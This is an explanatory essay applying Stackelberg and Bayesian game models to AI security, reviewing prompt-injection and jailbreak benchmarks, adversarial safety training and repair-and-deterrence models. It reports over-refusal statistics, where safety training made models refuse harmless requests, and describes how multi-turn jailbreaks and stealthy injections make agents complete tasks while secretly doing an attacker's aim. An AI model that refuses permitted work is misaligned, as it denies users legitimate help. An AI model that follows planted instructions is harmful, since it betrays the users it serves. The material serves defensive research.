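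Adding more attacker objectives improves safety because approximate attackers make different mistakes. If the maximum-cost attacker were exact, the extra objectives would not help. Attackers with new powers, such as the ability to change actions as well as observations, would be worth adding in either case.

### Acting on a belief about the attacker

An agent trained on several types still follows one policy against all of them. A defender with a good idea of which type it faces could avoid some of the lost reward by adapting to it. In a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game, the defender commits to a mixture of actions in each state, one of several attacker types responds, and their choices affect both the payoffs and the next state. The value of a state to the defender is

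$$V(s)=\max_x\sum_\theta\mu_s(\theta)\,Q^\theta\big(s,x,j^\theta(s,x)\big).$$

Here $Q^\theta$ is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the next state, $\mu_s(\theta)$ is the probability of type $\theta$ in state $s$, and $j^\theta$ is that type's best response. The defender can learn these values as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that each update solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game instead of picking the best action. This is often quick for small games. At a tenth of a second each, 100,000 updates would take just under three hours. The model has no separate cost limit, so the developer would have to add one.

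*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (October 2026) combines this kind of reasoning with a learning agent. A virtual power plant coordinates many small energy sources, such as solar panels and batteries. The defender secretly makes small changes to the power output of some of them and checks whether the expected voltage changes appear elsewhere. If they don't, someone may be tampering with the data or controls.

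The defender uses its current belief about the attacker to compute a Stackelberg action, $a^*$, and the learning agent pays a penalty of $\lambda_D\|a-a^*\|^2$ for choosing a different action $a$. The paper proves that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\text{utility gap}|\big]\;\le\;L_\theta\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}+\frac{L^2}{\lambda_D},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance of the defender's belief, and $L_\theta$ and $L$ limit how fast payoffs can change with the attacker's profile and the defender's action. With $L_\theta=2$, $L=1$ and $\lambda_D=10$, the bound is 1.1 when the variance is 0.25, and 0.3 when it is 0.01. A larger $\lambda_D$ also lowers the bound, but only by making the learning agent copy the Stackelberg action more closely.

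The expectation is over the defender's own belief, so a defender who is confident and wrong gets a small bound. Another problem is that the utility gap compares the best payoff against a possible attacker with the payoff the agent would get against the attacker it predicts, so it doesn't measure how the agent's action would do against an attacker it did not predict.

Suppose a constraint attacker has convinced the delivery company from the last section that it faces a goal attacker. The company checks distance on only a quarter of trips and expects to lose 0.25. If it had known the attacker's real type, its best strategy would also have lost 0.25, so the utility gap is zero. But its real expected loss is 0.75, because the attacker attacks the constraint.

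The attackers in the power-plant model differ in aggressiveness, stealth, timing and method, but not in whether they want to break a constraint or spoil the task. A defender that added this distinction would also have to check its chosen action against every attacker it couldn't rule out. That would bring back the worst-case calculation that its belief about which attacker it faces was supposed to replace.

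## How well do these models fit language models and their safeguards?

Like the robots in the earlier examples, a language model pursues a goal under a constraint. The goal is to be useful, for instance by answering a question or fixing a program, and the constraint is a rule against harmful output and unauthorised actions. The developer commits to a system, including any filters around the model, by releasing it. Attackers can test this system for as long as they like before choosing an attack, so the developer is the leader and the attacker is the follower, at least until the next update.

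A constraint attacker may be the user, who writes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a harmful answer past the safeguards. It may also be an outsider who plants instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read while working for someone else, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection is closer than jailbreaking to the attacks on the delivery robot, because the user is a victim and may judge the agent only by whether it finishes the job.

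A goal attacker would want the model to refuse harmless requests or leave tasks unfinished. Developers can cause the same failures by making a model too cautious. For example, Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often.

### Measuring usefulness and attack success separately

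AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, reports three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim (*SecOPD*, 2026). A single run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the same things for 19 models that work through a computer's command line. It combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks, for 26,220 attacked runs without any defence. Another language model judged whether each run completed the task and whether the attack succeeded. The last column shows attack success according to automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as altered credentials.

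| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success (judge) | Attack success (checks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 94.3% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.8% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 69.3% | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 8.4% | 8.6% |

GPT-5's results are the closest match to the stealthy attacks on simulated cars. It completed about as many tasks under attack as without one, yet about a quarter of the attacks succeeded. Its completion rate rose slightly under attack, but this means little because the rate without an attack comes from only 40 runs. The shares of completed tasks and successful attacks add up to 120.6%, so in at least 20.6% of attacked runs GPT-5 must have both finished the user's task and done what the attacker wanted. Someone who checked only whether the task was done would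 have missed the attacks in these runs, which make up more than three quarters of the successful attacks.

Attacks on most other models were easier to notice. Across the 18 models that ran both with and without attacks, average task completion fell from 63% to 53%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most attacks, but its task completion fell by 22 points, a result that an adversary attacking its goals would want. An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it doesn't get far enough to do harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that this reflects a spending limit that cut its runs short.

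Defences can reduce usefulness even when nobody attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks generated against the filtered agent still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks did without the filter.

This loss is avoidable. *CT0* (2026) compares two guards for an agent. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks and fell for 16 of 64 attacks. With one guard, it fell for only 4 attacks but completed only 13 tasks. With the other, it fell for 2 attacks and completed 22 tasks. The samples are small, but attack success alone would have made the guards look nearly equal.

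### A conversation as a game tree

A user can also spread an attack over a whole conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models this as a tree in which each node is the conversation so far and each branch is a possible reply or next prompt. After the attacker's opening prompt, the defender leads in every round by committing to a reply, which the attacker sees before writing the next prompt. If the conversation ends in a jailbreak, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

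In their example, the model receives a harmful request and can accept it, refuse it, or redirect the user to something safer. Accepting leads to a jailbreak, and refusing ends the conversation. Redirecting keeps the conversation going, so although it looks safe, the attacker can build on the reply with a follow-up that the model is more likely to accept.

Suppose redirecting is worth 0.2 more than refusing, because it helps harmless users who ask something similar. A defender who considers only the current reply would redirect. But if the follow-up succeeds 30% of the time, the difference becomes $0.2-0.3=-0.1$, and refusing is better. Redirecting is better only if the follow-up fails more than 80% of the time.

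The 0.2 is an addition to Han and Zhu's game, which has no reward for the defender being useful. The payoffs in their game always add up to zero, and the defender can never do better than to refuse everything. Their example also depends on the model making mistakes later. A model that always played perfectly could redirect now and refuse the follow-up, so redirecting would not lower its payoff.

The full tree is far too large to search, so Han and Zhu examine prompts similar to the current one. Let $v$ be 1 if the current prompt produces a jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar v$ be the average success of similar prompts. When $v=0$, the conversation is in a local equilibrium if

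$$\bar v\le v+\varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. If the model refuses a prompt but three in ten variations succeed, $\bar v$ is 0.3, and they call its safety fragile. The average can be misleading, however, because an attacker needs only one success. If one variation in a hundred works, $\bar v$ is only 0.01, but an attacker who tries all hundred will find it.

The Purple Agent defence simulates an attacker, records which prompts led to jailbreaks, and blocks new prompts that are close to them in meaning. In tests on four models, with 100 queries per run, it reduced jailbreaks by 29% to 79% against a basic search program and by 20% to 62% against a stronger one. With the defence, the number of jailbreaks found by the stronger program fell from 46 to 18 for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 34 to 27 for Llama-3.1-70B.

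Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocked prompts that the defence does little harm to ordinary use. But all the prompts came from the search programs, so we don't know how many harmless requests the defence would block.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, a 2025 paper from Meta by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, makes usefulness part of the game. Its method, AdvGame, trains a defender model and a separate attacker model at the same time. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning. The defender answers the rewritten request without being told whether it is harmful.

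| Original request | The defender's reward is for | The attacker's reward is for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflecting (offering safe, related information) | Getting the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Complying | Getting the defender to deflect |

The attacker therefore targets the agent's safety constraints when a request is harmful and the agent's goals when it is harmless. It does not have to weigh the two aims against each other, which avoids the problem with merged adversaries described earlier.

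A simpler design would give the attacker the negative of the defender's reward. Paulus and colleagues argue that this would make the attacker's task too easy. Suppose a good deflection scores 1 and any other reply to a harmful request scores 0. An attacker seeking the lowest score would then do equally well by eliciting a harmful answer or gibberish. Under AdvGame's rewards, the attacker gets nothing for gibberish, because it is neither compliance nor a good deflection. The game is therefore not zero-sum, since both sides do badly when the defender produces gibberish.

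The defender's objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{def}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is the rewritten request, $y$ is the reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The second term penalises the defender for moving too far from the original model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The attacker's objective has the same form. In practice, a judge model compares two replies and picks the better one, because language models are better at comparing replies than at scoring them. If the attacker changes the meaning of a request, that rewrite automatically loses to one that keeps it.

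Paulus and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared AdvGame with the original models and with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both sides of a zero-sum game. In the table, lower is better in the first four rows and higher is better in the rest.

| Test (%) | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
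|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies: HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Harmful replies: WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmful replies: DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Harmful replies: WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| Harmless requests answered: WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
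| Harmless requests answered: XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| General knowledge: MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Open-ended tasks: ArenaHard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame made both models safer on all four safety tests, and it beat Self-RedTeam in seven of the eight comparisons. It left general knowledge almost unchanged and improved performance on open-ended tasks. But the Llama model refused many more of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak that look harmful, answering 98.8% of them before training and 69.9% afterwards. It improved slightly on XSTest, which also tests for such refusals.

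In the same study, a version of Llama without its safeguards gave harmful replies far more often than the original and scored lower on all four general tests of usefulness, including 24.1 against 33.6 on ArenaHard. Removing the safeguards may have damaged the model in other ways, but this result gives no sign that unsafe models are more useful in general. If language models have tempting policies, the extra reward probably comes from requests near the boundary of what the rules allow.

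The fixed tests above may understate what a determined attacker could do. Against three attack methods that adapt to the target, AdvGame's models gave harmful replies to 7% to 25% of requests, compared with 43% to 62% for the original models. The highest rates came from a kind of attack that the training was not designed to cover.

Much of the improvement seems to come from technical choices rather than from the game itself. With the full method, Qwen's rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak was 8.5%. It was 16.6% when the attacker did not improve during training, and 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them. None of these tests changed only the attacker's reward, so we can't tell how much the general-sum design contributed.

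Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a single Nash equilibrium, but the proof lets the defender's reply depend on whether the original request was harmful. A real model has to infer this from the wording. If harmful and harmless users might write the same thing, the best reply depends on how common each kind of user is, as in a Bayesian game.

### When is finding and repairing failures enough?

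Developers also keep testing their systems and repairing the failures they find. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when this process eventually stops every attack. For a fixed list of $N$ attacks, they make three assumptions:

- **Discovery:** in every round, each attack that still works has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of being found, whatever has happened before.
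- **Repair:** the developer successfully repairs every failure it finds before the next round.
- **Retention:** later updates never undo an earlier repair.

An attack then survives $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^t$. The chance that any of the $N$ attacks survives is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

$$P(\text{some attack still works})\;\le\;N(1-\epsilon)^t\;\le\;Ne^{-\epsilon t}.$$

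To make this at most $\delta$, it is enough to continue for

$$t\ge\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

rounds, where the logarithm is natural. With 1,000 attacks, a 5% chance of finding each one per round, and a target of 99% confidence, this is $\log(100{,}000)/0.05\approx230.3$, or 231 rounds. Doubling the number of attacks adds only 14 rounds, but halving the chance of discovery doubles the total to 461.

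The slow growth with $N$ makes the problem look easier than it is. If 1,000 attacks each have a 5% chance of discovery per round, the developer must find and repair an average of 50 in the first round, which a team that can handle only one per round can't do. The number of rounds also depends largely on the attack that is hardest to find. If 999 attacks have a 5% chance of discovery and the last has a 0.1% chance, the same method gives about 4,600 rounds.

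Developers need far fewer rounds to stop every attack when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Suppose the developer tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random in each round. If each repair stops only the attack tested, stopping them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form 50 equal families and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 225 rounds. The developer can still eventually succeed if some repairs fail, as long as the failed repairs do no damage.

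#### When repairs do not last

Retention is harder to guarantee, because further training can weaken a model's existing safeguards. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A newer model is therefore not always safer in every respect, though this result does not show that any particular repair failed.

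The result changes if repairs fail even rarely. Suppose the developer finds and repairs each working attack with probability 5% per round, but each repaired attack starts working again with probability 0.1%. In the long run, a share of $0.001/(0.001+0.05)$ of the attacks, or about 20 of the 1,000, will be working at any time, however long the testing continues.

Majumdar and Chavan suggest that developers keep a growing list of known attacks and check every update against all of them. Developers would also keep a list of harmless requests that the system must not block, since otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass. Their small proof of concept in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, can verify the listed cases, but covering a whole family of attacks would need a further argument.

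#### When the list of attacks keeps growing

When a model accepts longer conversations or gains new tools, new attacks become possible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that each attack is still repaired eventually, provided its chance of discovery never falls below some minimum. But there may never be a time when all of them have been repaired.

Suppose that in each round ten new attacks become possible and the developer has a 5% chance of finding and repairing each existing one. The number of working attacks settles at about 200, because the developer then repairs an average of ten per round, which offsets the ten new ones. Each attack lasts only 20 rounds on average, but an attacker always has about 200 to look for. If the developer stopped extending the system, the list of possible attacks would be finite again and the original result would apply.

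### When does investment deter an attacker?

If some attacks always remain, the developer could still try to make looking for them unprofitable. In Majumdar and Chavan's second model, the developer first chooses how much to spend on testing and repair, and the attacker then chooses how much effort to spend searching for a vulnerability. The developer finds it at rate $m$ and the attacker at rate $ra$, where $a$ is the attacker's effort and $r$ is how productive that effort is. If the attacker finds it first, the attack works until the developer repairs it, which takes $1/\mu$ on average. The attacker's expected payoff is

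$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m}-c_A a,$$

where $v$ is the attacker's gain per unit of time and $c_A$ is the cost of each unit of effort. The attacker does best by not searching at all when

$$m\mu\ge\frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

Faster discovery makes the attacker less likely to succeed, and faster repair makes success less valuable. With $v=4$ and $r=c_A=1$, the product of the two rates must be at least 4 to deter the attacker. If both rates are 1, the attacker chooses to search and succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates or quadrupling either one would deter the attacker.

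Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. Suppose an attack costs the developer 8 per unit of time, raising the discovery rate by 1 costs 1.5, and raising the repair rate by 1 costs 2. With no extra spending, the expected loss is 4. The cheapest way to deter the attacker costs about 3.4. Raising the discovery rate to 1.09 and the repair rate to 1.63 brings the total, including remaining losses, to about 3.0, and the attacker then succeeds one time in three. This is the lowest expected total, but a developer with a strict limit on harm could not accept it.

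These figures are illustrative, since Majumdar and Chavan did not estimate the costs from real attacks. The model also leaves out any loss of usefulness that repairs cause.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A constrained decision process requires a measure of harm that can be added up and compared with a limit, and language models have no agreed measure like this. In *INFUSE*, 12.6% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded according to the judge, and 19.6% according to the automatic checks. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was only 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A committee of three judges reached 0.92, so better measurement is possible. But these methods still count each attack as either a success or a failure, so a minor change to a file counts as much as a stolen password. Comparisons like those in AdvGame don't solve this, because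 they show which reply is worse but not whether the total harm exceeds a limit.

Security games also assume that the defender can list the targets. A language model's resistance to the attacks on a list may reveal little about its resistance to others. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, against attacks with a fixed set of aims and attacks with aims closer to the user's task. Every model did worse when the aims were closer to the task. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which is specially trained against prompt injection, gave way in 3.2% of cases with the fixed aims when the attacker had three attempts. The rate was 36.7% when the attacker wanted a plausible but incorrect result, and 18.4% when it wanted a harmful one.

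A worst-case commitment can protect a short list of constraints against attackers with unknown aims, as with the three-constraint robot. It is much harder to apply when nobody can list all the ways to break a rule. Developers can get closer to such a list by restricting what an agent can do. For example, an agent with no way to send messages can't leak a file by email, whatever instructions it reads.

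Attackers of language models also often lose little when they fail. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* describes a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept finding new successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end.

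An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, attempts that take few resources correspond to a low $c_A$. If $c_A$ in the example above fell from 1 to 0.01, the developer would have to make both discovery and repair 20 times faster than at the start to deter the attacker, instead of twice as fast. Suspending an account after a failed attempt makes further attempts harder only if a new account is hard to get, and an attacker who uses prompt injection may not have an account to suspend.
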